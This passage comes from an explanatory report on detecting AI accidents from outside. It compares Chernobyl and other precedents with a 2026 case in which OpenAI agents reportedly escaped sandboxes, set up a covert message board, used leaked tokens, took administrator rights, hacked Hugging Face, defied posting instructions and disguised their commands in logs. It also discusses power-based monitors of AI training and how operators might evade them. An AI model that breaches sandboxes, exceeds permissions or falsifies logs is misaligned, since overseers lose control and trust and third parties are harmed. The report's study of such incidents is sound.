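# Whether accidents in AI projects can be detected from outside

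## How radioactive fallout reveals a concealed accident

An AI accident is an unintended event in building, testing or running an AI system that causes serious harm or could have caused it. It would often begin on a company's or government's computers, and the people running the project would usually know first. If they kept it quiet, would outsiders find out?

Nuclear accidents offer a hopeful precedent. In 1986 Swedish scientists worked out that a reactor had failed somewhere in the Soviet Union before Moscow announced the Chernobyl disaster. In 2017 laboratories across Europe tracked a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no state has admitted releasing. Each accident left a signature, meaning a physical or digital change that an accident causes and that someone outside the project could observe. Detection means noticing that something unusual has happened. Attribution, which is harder,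 means establishing what caused it and who was responsible. Both require a baseline, the normal level and variation of a signal, to compare readings against. Whether outsiders could discover AI accidents in the same way depends on what made this possible in the nuclear cases, where detection was messier than short accounts suggest.

### Forsmark, April 1986

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on the night of April 25 to 26, 1986, and contaminated air reached Sweden on April 27. Sweden had 25 permanent stations that recorded gamma radiation around the clock, a legacy of the bomb tests around 1960. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection reports in *Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden* (1986) that radiation levels at some of these stations began to rise on April 27. The institute began to collect the stations' data systematically only on April 28, after a power plant had raised the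 alarm.

That plant was Forsmark, on the Baltic coast about 150 kilometers north of Stockholm and some 1,100 kilometers from Chernobyl, according to Energia.gr. The meteorologist Christer Persson told the Kyiv Post that a radiation monitor there went off for one employee after another just before 7 on Monday morning. Accounts differ on whether the first people to set it off were arriving or leaving. They had picked up the contamination outdoors. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) mentions radioactivity on cars, on the ground and in puddles.

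The plant detected the fallout quickly, but nobody there suspected an accident in Ukraine. Cliff Robinson, an engineer who set off the detectors, feared at first that someone had exploded a nuclear bomb, according to TheJournal.ie (2016). The managers suspected their own reactors. A log of the day, published by the nuclear energy archive Laka Foundation, shows that staff had found all three reactor blocks clean within an hour of its first entry, yet the plant still shut its gates, evacuated most of its people and prepared to take one reactor off the grid. At Studsvik, a research center some 200 kilometers down the coast, managers in a crisis meeting also thought the leak was their own, from one of their laboratories.

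The correction came from a network of very sensitive air samplers that Sweden's National Defence Research Institute ran to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The radiation institute heard from Forsmark at around 10:00 and convened its emergency group at 10:30. The news reached the defence institute at 12:15, and its staff at once analyzed the filter they had just taken from the Stockholm station. From the proportions of the radioactive isotopes on it (variants of an element that differ in mass), they could tell that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Every morning the weather service also sent the network a calculation of where the air at each station had come from. Stockholm's air had come from Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five candidates in the Soviet Union: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The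 radiation institute had this list at around 13:00, six hours after the first alarm.

Frigyes Reisch was one of five staff members at the Swedish nuclear inspectorate who had an hour to find the cause. In Nuclear Engineering International, he describes how they reached the same answer by a rougher method. Plants farther west had lower contamination, so the source lay to the east. The samples contained no cobalt, which meant that the fuel had no stainless steel around it and so did not come from a ship's reactor. Reisch recalls that the group found the conclusion hard to reach for political reasons, because Swedish debate dealt only with the harm that Swedish reactors might do to neighboring countries. The Soviet Union confirmed the accident that evening.

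The readings left little doubt that the fallout came from a reactor. Outdoor radiation rose to about 100 times its usual level near the town of Gävle and about 10 times at Umeå in the north, though some stations registered no increase. Early filters held around 40 different radioactive isotopes. On a filter that sampled Stockholm's air from April 28 to 30, the activity of tellurium-132 was 2.3 times that of cesium-137, and the activity of cesium-134 was 0.49 times that of cesium-137. Tellurium-132 loses half its activity in about three days, so the material was fresh. Cesium-134 builds up slowly in the fuel of a working reactor, and a bomb makes almost none of it.

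### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On October 2, 2017, an Italian laboratory alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network that now links laboratories in 22 countries, to ruthenium-106 in the air of Milan. It was a Monday, when most European laboratories change their weekly filters, and later that day Czech, Austrian and Norwegian colleagues reported the isotope too. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,120 air measurements and about 200 measurements of material on the ground, from about 330 sampling locations. World Nuclear News, in *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, reported 176 measuring stations in 29 countries.

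The highest concentration, at Zimnicea in Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic meter of air, or roughly one radioactive decay every six seconds in each cubic meter. This is harmless, but it is more than 17,000 times the lowest concentration that the network's less sensitive laboratories can typically detect. Ruthenium-106 had not appeared in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl, so there was no background level to mask the cloud.

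Identifying the source took longer and was done largely by elimination. A reactor accident would have released many substances together, but this cloud carried almost nothing but ruthenium. That suggested a plant for reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel. The measurements did not fit Russian officials' suggestion that the ruthenium came from a satellite that burned up during re-entry. A satellite would have left more ruthenium high in the atmosphere than near the ground, but mountain stations measured less than nearby valley stations. The filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its activity every 39 days, so hardly any would have remained in a satellite's power source. Masson and colleagues rejected another early explanation, that the release happened in Romania, where the readings were highest. Stations across about 600 kilometers of the country detected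 the cloud at the same time, and a cloud must travel far to grow that wide.

Air that reached Zimnicea on September 30 had passed close to Mayak around September 25. Mayak is a Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals with a reprocessing plant. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, a French study, worked backward from the measured concentrations and also identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin.

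Mayak denied being the source. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked 43 states for data and possible sources, and none declared an accident. In *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) considered a zone between the Volga and the Urals the most plausible origin, but could not determine the exact location. ENSREG asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and got no positive answer. A French non-governmental organization took eight soil samples around Mayak, none closer than about 16 kilometers. One had raised ruthenium levels, which was not enough evidence to establish whether Mayak was the source.

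The best later evidence came from a filter in Vienna. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium on it and on four filters from before and after the episode. Those four matched natural ruthenium, but the Vienna filter differed by tens of percent, in a pattern that fits used fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel. Outsiders thus know the kind of plant, the kind of fuel, the approximate day and the probable site, but not what went wrong inside. Masson and colleagues suggest that the plant may have been preparing a radiation source for a neutrino experiment in Italy, which would explain why the fuel was unusually fresh, but no one in a position to know has confirmed this.

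### Five conditions

The two cases worked because five things were true at once.

1. The accident emitted something. Had Mayak's own filters held the ruthenium back, Milan would have found nothing, however bad the fault inside.
2. The carrier crossed the fence without permission. Wind needs no visa. Soil samples and inspections do need the owner's consent, and there the ruthenium investigation stalled.
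3. Sensors were already in place. Sweden had built its samplers to watch for bomb tests and Forsmark had its gate monitors to protect staff, so neither existed to watch Soviet power stations. By August 1987 the region's coverage was good enough for at least five countries to notice a leak from a Soviet underground test, as Bjurman, de Geer and colleagues (1990) report in *The detection of radioactive material from a venting underground nuclear explosion*. Somebody also has to look at the data, as the gamma stations of April 27 show.
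4. The baseline was low and known. For ruthenium-106 it was practically zero. Radioactive xenon is a worse signal, because healthy reactors release it too: Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Radioxenon Releases from A Nuclear Power Plant*, studied such releases from Forsmark itself alongside measurements of xenon in Stockholm's air, 110 kilometers away. A whiff of xenon may mean nothing more than a reactor starting up.
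5. The substance pointed to its source. Isotope ratios identified the kind of event, and weather records narrowed down the place.

### Sverdlovsk, where there was no such plume

An accident can kill dozens of people without meeting most of these conditions. An anthrax outbreak in April and May 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million east of the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak of spores from a military laboratory in the city, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

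Spores escaped on the wind, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) estimates the quantity at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, and the farthest deaths it traced were of livestock 50 kilometers away. No foreign network sampled the air for anthrax as Sweden's did for fallout. The only signs of the release were illness and death among people and sheep, all inside a closed country, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Anthrax had also circulated among animals in the region since before 1917, so an outbreak did not by itself point to an accident. When Soviet physicians blamed contaminated meat in a 1988 presentation in the United States, the future investigators who attended found the explanation plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

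Fieldwork in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, finally established the source. The team had a list of 68 of the dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives, and then asked where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place on a map, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, with the military laboratory, Compound 19, at its northern end. Six villages where livestock had died lay along the same line farther south.

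Five army reservists among the patients helped date the accident. They lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended classes at a base inside the strip, beginning on Monday, April 2. Archived airport records show that between then and the first known illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. During the rest of April, fewer than 2% of wind reports had that direction.

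Natural anthrax is almost always a skin infection, so inhaled anthrax should arouse suspicion, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* points out. Local pathologists had diagnosed anthrax in 42 autopsies, but their evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores became public only in 1993. Meselson and colleagues identified the place and day of the release but left its cause open. The usual explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons program, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

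### Weighing a sign

Forsmark's gate alarm and the Stockholm air filter were both signs of the same accident, but the filter was far better evidence. Probability theory expresses the difference with the likelihood ratio: how probable a sign is if there was an accident, divided by how probable it is if there was none. The ratio converts the odds that an observer gave to an accident before seeing the sign (the prior odds) into the odds afterward (the posterior odds):

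posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the odds that a big foreign reactor accident is contaminating Sweden on any given morning are 1 to 10,000. Such an accident would set off the gate monitors with a probability of 0.9, and they go off for some ordinary reason on one day in a hundred. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection had published a report that year on a false alarm at Forsmark on March 6, less than eight weeks before the real one. The likelihood ratio of a gate alarm is then 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, and the posterior odds are 90 to 10,000, or about 1 to 111. On those numbers, the managers were right to look at their own plant first.

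The prior odds are the same for the filter, and an accident upwind would again produce the sign with a probability of about 0.9. Without a reactor accident, though, a filter is very unlikely to collect dozens of fresh fission products in the proportions found in reactor fuel. A bomb produces different proportions, and a hospital source releases only one or two isotopes. If a filter showed the reactor mixture without an accident on one day in 100,000, the likelihood ratio would be 90,000 and the posterior odds 9 to 1 in favor of an accident. The ratio is this large almost entirely because hardly anything else puts that mixture in the air.

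The same calculation can compare two possible causes, as attribution requires. Traces of ruthenium-103 are likely if the source was recently used fuel but almost impossible if it was an old satellite battery, so finding them is strong evidence for fuel over a battery.

The absence of a sign can also be evidence about whether an accident happened. If an accident produces a sign with probability p, and the sign appears without an accident with probability q, then not seeing it multiplies the odds of an accident by the likelihood ratio (1 − p) / (1 − q). When q is close to zero, a p of 0.9 cuts the odds to about a tenth, while a p of 0.05 barely changes them. Europe's air samplers detected nothing from the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in April 1979, but they could not have detected anthrax, so their readings were not evidence against an accident there.

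The five conditions fit into this formula. Emission, a carrier that crosses the fence and sensors in place together determine how probable a sign is when there has been an accident. The baseline determines how often the same sign appears without one. A substance that points to its source lets outsiders choose between rival explanations. The same five questions therefore apply to each candidate signal of an AI accident, from a data center's electricity use to the odd behavior of a released model: whether the accident changes the signal, whether the change gets out without the owner's consent, whether anyone outside is already measuring it, how often the signal changes for ordinary reasons, and whether an outsider can tell whose accident it was.

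## What an AI accident changes, and who holds the record

An AI accident mostly changes data, including files, settings, logs and sometimes the model itself. The computers involved keep drawing power and giving off heat, usually at about the same rate as before. They release nothing like the radioactive material from a damaged reactor, which outsiders can detect even if the operator tells no one. An outsider's chance of detecting an AI accident therefore depends first on whose computers hold the data, which varies with the stage of the work.

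### Where the work happens

Large AI models run in data centers, which are buildings with thousands of specialized chips and the power supply and cooling they need. Some developers own their own data centers, and others rent machines from cloud companies. Electricity suppliers and cloud companies also keep records, but these mostly cover how much a customer used and include much less about what the customer used it for.

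In a training run, software gives the model examples or tasks and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, according to how well it does. The developer keeps copies of the weights, charts of the model's scores and, when the model practices tasks, transcripts of its attempts. The transcripts can also include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act.

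Developers also test their models, often as agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. The tests run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that is meant to keep the model away from other systems but is rarely sealed completely. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 that its agents could install software from an internal store and some could view web pages through a relay the company controlled. Tests leave transcripts, scores, and network logs of what the agents tried to reach.

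Employees may then use the model for their own work before any release. At this stage an agent handles real code, chat channels and cloud accounts, and leaves traces in all of them. Outsiders routinely hold part of the record only once there is a public product. Customers have the model's answers and the traces of what it did on their machines. The developer has the customer's account details and IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and often shows which company's network it belongs to.

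*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which of these records developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request, with particular emphasis on the chain of thought and tool use. But investigators have to know that an incident happened before they can request its records.

### Six kinds of accident

The table sorts accidents by what they change. One accident can pass through several rows.

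| What goes wrong | Physical change | Digital change | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves inside a test | None beyond the power that the test uses anyway | Transcripts, scores, files in the sandbox | Developer |
| A model uses the developer's own computers without permission | Perhaps a heavier load on some machines | New accounts, changed settings, security alerts, outages | Developer, and partly the cloud company if the machines are rented |
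| A model acts on other organizations' systems | Usually none | Logins, files, messages and traffic on those systems | Victim, developer and the intermediaries that carry or host the traffic; the public, if the model posts openly |
| Weights leave the developer's control | None, unless someone carries out a disk | A large outgoing transfer, then a copy on other computers | Developer and network operators at first, later whoever hosts the copy |
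| The developer releases a model that is faulty or that someone has secretly altered | None at first | Different weights, and different answers in some situations | Users and the public have the answers; the developer has the training history |
| A model causes physical damage | Broken equipment, injuries, a power cut | Commands and sensor readings | Victims, emergency services and the equipment's operator; the developer may have the transcript |

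An accident leaves a signature only if it affects something that outsiders own or can watch. Accidents in the first row do not. In one example from OpenAI's report, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behavior more likely later. The episode produced only a transcript, a score and a small adjustment to the weights. Accidents in the second row are nearly as private. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that logged into other machines assigned to its user and, for no good reason, tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees.

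Outsiders know of many cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44, of which 25 had elements of both overreach and deception. The catalogue cannot show how many other incidents went unrecorded.

Even when an accident reaches people outside the company, they may not recognize it as one. During an internal test, an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's own instructions asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model left its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but some contestants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions,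 from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from a rival model, Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

This accident was public from the first minute, and outsiders built on its results. But the contest exists to collect improved training methods, so a post with an improved method is about as likely without an accident as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). To recognize the accident, outsiders also needed to know that the model had disobeyed an instruction, and that fact was in OpenAI's records.

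Stealing model weights, unlike stealing a machine, can leave the original in place. The developer may notice a large outgoing transfer, and a network operator may have recorded its size without knowing what it contained. After that, the evidence is on whatever machines run the copy.

Once a model is released, its developer no longer controls all the evidence, because anyone can question the model and keep the answers. How much this helps outsiders detect an accident depends on the fault. Users will probably notice a fault that spoils every tenth answer, but they may never notice a secret alteration that takes effect only after a rare phrase.

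An AI accident that causes physical damage comes closest to Chernobyl, since people will notice a wrecked machine or a blackout without access to anyone's logs. But machines break and grids fail for many reasons, so investigators would need the operator's or developer's records to establish that an AI system gave the command that caused the damage.

### Inside OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. While explaining that break-in, OpenAI also revealed an earlier accident, most of which had stayed on its own computers. It first disclosed the earlier accident on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The software developer Simon Willison compiled a list of dates from the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The technical report added more details.

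The activity took place in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Its maker, JFrog, also offers it as a cloud service, but OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without contacting the internet directly. JFrog might have noticed the activity if it had happened on the cloud service, which JFrog runs, but only OpenAI was in a position to notice it on OpenAI's copy.

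An outsider could not have seen any of the events that turned the package store Artifactory into a message board for agents. Agents first wrote a file there on April 20. On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent looked for a way around the block, failed, and left a file in Artifactory in the process. Google had no trace of this because the agent never got through. On May 12 another agent, which lacked a file of protein data, left a note asking others for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own. They could post without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

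By May 26 some agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time an internal team observed both the message board and the unauthorized internet access, so people at OpenAI had the essential facts six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board or its significance.

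On June 26 agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check for open network connections on other computers. The staff who responded traced the sweep to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

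OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Forsmark's managers had a similar difficulty with their gate alarm. But OpenAI's responders could read everything the agents had done, while the alert produced no sign outside the company.

The agents kept Artifactory so busy that it stopped working late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorized user account, altered settings and other signs that someone had taken over the program with full administrator rights. They took it offline the same day. Outsiders could not have learned of the outage from customer complaints, because this Artifactory served agents in the research environment. OpenAI paused some tests and resumed its hacking tests on July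 7. The pause may have lowered the load on some chips for a day or two. This is the only physical change that the published accounts suggest, and they give no figure for it.

OpenAI is first known to have told an outside organization about any of this on July 6, when it reported the flaw in Artifactory to JFrog. OpenAI does not state whether JFrog also heard about the agents. JFrog's public account, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), appeared on July 27. A day later, Willison (2026) pointed out that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. By then the Hugging Face break-in was public, so readers could make the connection. On their own, the release notes would have looked like the result of routine security research.

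According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI believed after July 4 that it had solved the problem. It had replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which removed the agents' messages from view. But it kept the model, and agents based on that model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. On July 8 the agents set up a new board by a different method. The accident had probably left a trace in the model's weights as well as in the logs, and no one outside could examine those weights.

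### The traces of May

Some activity did reach other companies' computers at the time. On May 13 an agent whose training run had permission to use the web searched Hugging Face for the missing protein file. It also tried an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which a Hugging Face user had left exposed in public. On May 26 agents in an unrelated research job found six more such tokens. In less than 80 minutes that evening, agents

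- requested the same file from two datasets, one of them published by OpenAI;
- saved a file in a Hugging Face user's repository and asked the site to create a private dataset;
- set up two small web applications that passed requests on to other sites, and ran a Google search through one of them;
- applied for access to two restricted datasets.

OpenAI says the saved file is the earliest that its agents are confirmed to have written to an external platform. It has found no evidence linking that evening's activity to the July break-in.

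Several parties therefore held part of the record in May, perhaps without knowing it. Hugging Face had the most, but its logs would have shown actions by real user accounts with valid tokens. The account holders could have come across a dataset or an application they had not made. The owners of the restricted datasets would have had two access requests among others, and Google would have had a single search that appeared to come from Hugging Face. Each party had a more ordinary explanation than an AI accident, such as a new project or a thief with a leaked token.

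The link to OpenAI was also weak. The first requests passed through OpenAI's own web relay, so the IP addresses in Hugging Face's logs may have pointed to OpenAI or its cloud provider. But AI developers download from Hugging Face all the time, so such an address would not have stood out. OpenAI's report does not mention anyone outside the company raising the matter in May or June.

The report also omits an episode in which agents exchanged messages on a public German wiki, where, according to Euronext, a moderator began deleting their pages in June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September, one day after outside researchers described the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed it.

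### Access to the developer's record

Even an outside investigation depends on the developer's cooperation when the developer holds nearly all the records. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access as unusually broad, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the period they studied, which began on June 26 and so excluded May. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, and none of the message board from that time. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

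OpenAI told METR that the switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory had erased the old messages. But in its own report, OpenAI wrote that it had preserved the old copy's storage, and quoted a note from May 12. Both statements can be true if the messages disappeared from the running system while OpenAI kept the old disk, but no one can check this without access to that disk.

AI agents can also falsify the record. METR estimates that in over 7% of the July transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless the company keeps a second log that the agents could not reach. Nuclear fallout does not have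 this problem, because the isotopes a reactor releases cannot be altered to resemble those from a hospital source.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company is introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, which might have helped the team that noticed the agents in May. The framework is voluntary. European law requires some reporting, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the requirement may not cover the model, used only inside OpenAI, that carried out most of the July break-in.

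## Electricity use of data centers

Electricity use meets two of the five conditions better than most signals of an AI accident. A data center usually gets its power through lines that someone else owns, and utilities already measure how much it uses. However, the link between electricity use and an accident is weak, because an agent that escapes its sandbox does much the same computing as one that stays inside.

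### From a computing job to a load on the grid

An AI chip draws more power the more it computes. When an Nvidia H100 stops computing to exchange results with other chips, its power draw falls by 80% almost at once, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth out such changes. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the power used for cooling rises and falls with the power used for computing, but more slowly.

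In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and pause together because none can begin the next step until all have finished their share of the current one and combined their results, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. Each cycle takes about a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how, if a single training job occupies most of a data center, the chips' simultaneous changes in power draw add up to large swings for the whole site. Grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle per second, before *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) appeared.

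Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks, lacks the synchronized power peaks of training because requests start and end at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which the peaks of training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, while inference left about 21%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks, alternates between inference and updates to the model's weights.

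The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test. Agents run on inference, so the test would have kept chips busy even if the agents had followed the rules.

### Who can measure the load

A data center's operator can read the power use of every chip, and the utility meters the electricity the site buys. Billing requires only averages over many minutes, which hide the rhythm of training, but some utilities also have much faster instruments. Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia, uses synchrophasors, sensors that measure voltage and current on the grid many times a second. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of Dominion's readings contained a rhythm of about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds, which came from AI training but was at first mistaken for a grid stability problem.

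Dominion also recorded an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that came from an area full of data centers and lasted about two hours. The utility detected the oscillation and narrowed down the area with its own sensors, but it needed the facility's owner to confirm that the facility's backup-power units were the cause.

The public can sometimes get hourly figures. Analysts at FactSet, a financial data company, use data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to track the load at individual substations. FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026) reports that the highest hourly loads at two substations next to the Stargate campus in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, rose by a combined total of about 400 megawatts (MW) in 2026.

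Electricity use gives a rough idea of a data center's size, as satellite images can. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how much computing it does. They expect this to expose only large violations of an agreement, and note that an operator could mask the energy use or put the data center inside a power plant.

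### Telling training from other work

Some researchers hope to use power readings to enforce agreements that limit AI training. They need to distinguish training from other computing without relying on what the operator tells them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle state. Then they trained software to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and tested it on models it had not encountered. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights, which depends more on memory than on calculation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes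 a replica of the software that scored 0.933 on 300 separate recordings, compared with 0.955 for the original, on a scale that balances missed cases against false alarms.

The probe took 10 million readings a second from a few centimeters of cable. A verifier is more likely to get a meter on the supply of a whole building, where many jobs mix. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for that position. It looks for the once-a-second rhythm, which is harder than it sounds because the rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links clog up. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

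score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) / number of frames

A real training rhythm scores high because it stays strong while it drifts slowly. The random fluctuations of inference can be strong for a moment, but following them from frame to frame adds too many penalties for them to score high. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted by a typical 0.4 Hz. The new detector found all of the drifting runs.

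The table compares these two methods with one by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who used the power, memory and activity counters built into the chip.

| Study | Sensor | Main result | Hardest disguise tested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip, one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy | 42.6% of training caught | The operator's software |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's cables, 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | The chip itself |
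| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's supply, at least two readings a second | At least 96% of runs caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught over a day | The building's power input |

Only the last method works from the edge of the site, and its results come from simulated power data. Other equipment with a cycle similar to that of training also triggers it. Kimpson and colleagues mention a power controller on an Nvidia chip that oscillates when no training is under way.

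Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% in the tests on the H200. To avoid detection through the building's electricity meter, an operator has to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. In small-scale trials, this took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

For accidents, these methods could at best expose a large training run that should not exist, such as one on chips that an operator has declared to be serving customers. In the building-level simulations, the training run made up 90% of the AI load by default, and it never made up less than a fifth in the tests that tried to disguise it. An agent that secretly trained a model on 1% of the chips would be far below that range. An agent that used its allotted chips to attack another company would be running inference, so its electricity use would look like ordinary inference.

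### Smoothing the swings

Operators have their own reasons to remove large, regular swings in power use, which can strain power equipment and destabilize a grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, examines remedies in software, in the chips and in the building's power supply.

Several other designs followed in 2026. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* describes software that keeps chips' power use high by giving them extra work during the pauses. On a large training cluster, it removed the training pulses completely. The *EasyRider* design smooths power use in the power supply of each rack of chips, spreading a jump that takes milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* proposes a method that needs no batteries, which is to delay the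 start of some training jobs by a few seconds so that the peaks of one job coincide with the dips of another.

All of these smoothing methods make a detector that relies on the rhythm of the load less useful, whether or not the operator has anything to hide. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough energy storage would erase the rhythm altogether. As smoothing becomes more common, a steady load becomes weaker evidence that a site is not training a model. But a device that smooths changes over half a minute cannot hide a shutdown that lasts for days.

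### The load losses in northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, data centers in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing some 1,500 MW from the grid. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced the drop to the harmless failure of a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a power line from surges. As automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

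Data centers have backup power to protect their computers from dips in grid voltage. Some also count the dips and typically disconnect from the grid after three within a minute. In one incident, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand. NERC learned about the counting from the data centers' owners. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the load.

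Demand in the same area fell by about 1,500 MW on February 17, 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports a loss of about 3,800 MW at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, the largest that PJM has experienced. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in 65 seconds.

Dominion's preliminary finding is that a power line fault caused the data centers to disconnect from the grid. Part of a conductor had pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly and the connection had overheated. The data centers were back on the grid within 30 minutes. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in the day before the disconnection, so an outsider looking for physical signs of trouble at an AI company could have mistaken the fault for one.

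These events show that grid operators quickly notice a large enough change in load. But they can't tell from a drop in load alone whether the computers have stopped, because a data center can switch to backup power and keep working.

A sensor in a household socket could have detected the losses of load, because the frequency of the current is almost the same across the whole eastern grid. The frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to a peak of 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026, roughly 0.02 to 0.03 Hz for every 1,000 MW lost. At that rate, a 100 MW cluster that shut down suddenly would raise it by about 0.003 Hz, which is less than it routinely varies as people switch equipment on and off.

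### A takeover of 1,000 chips

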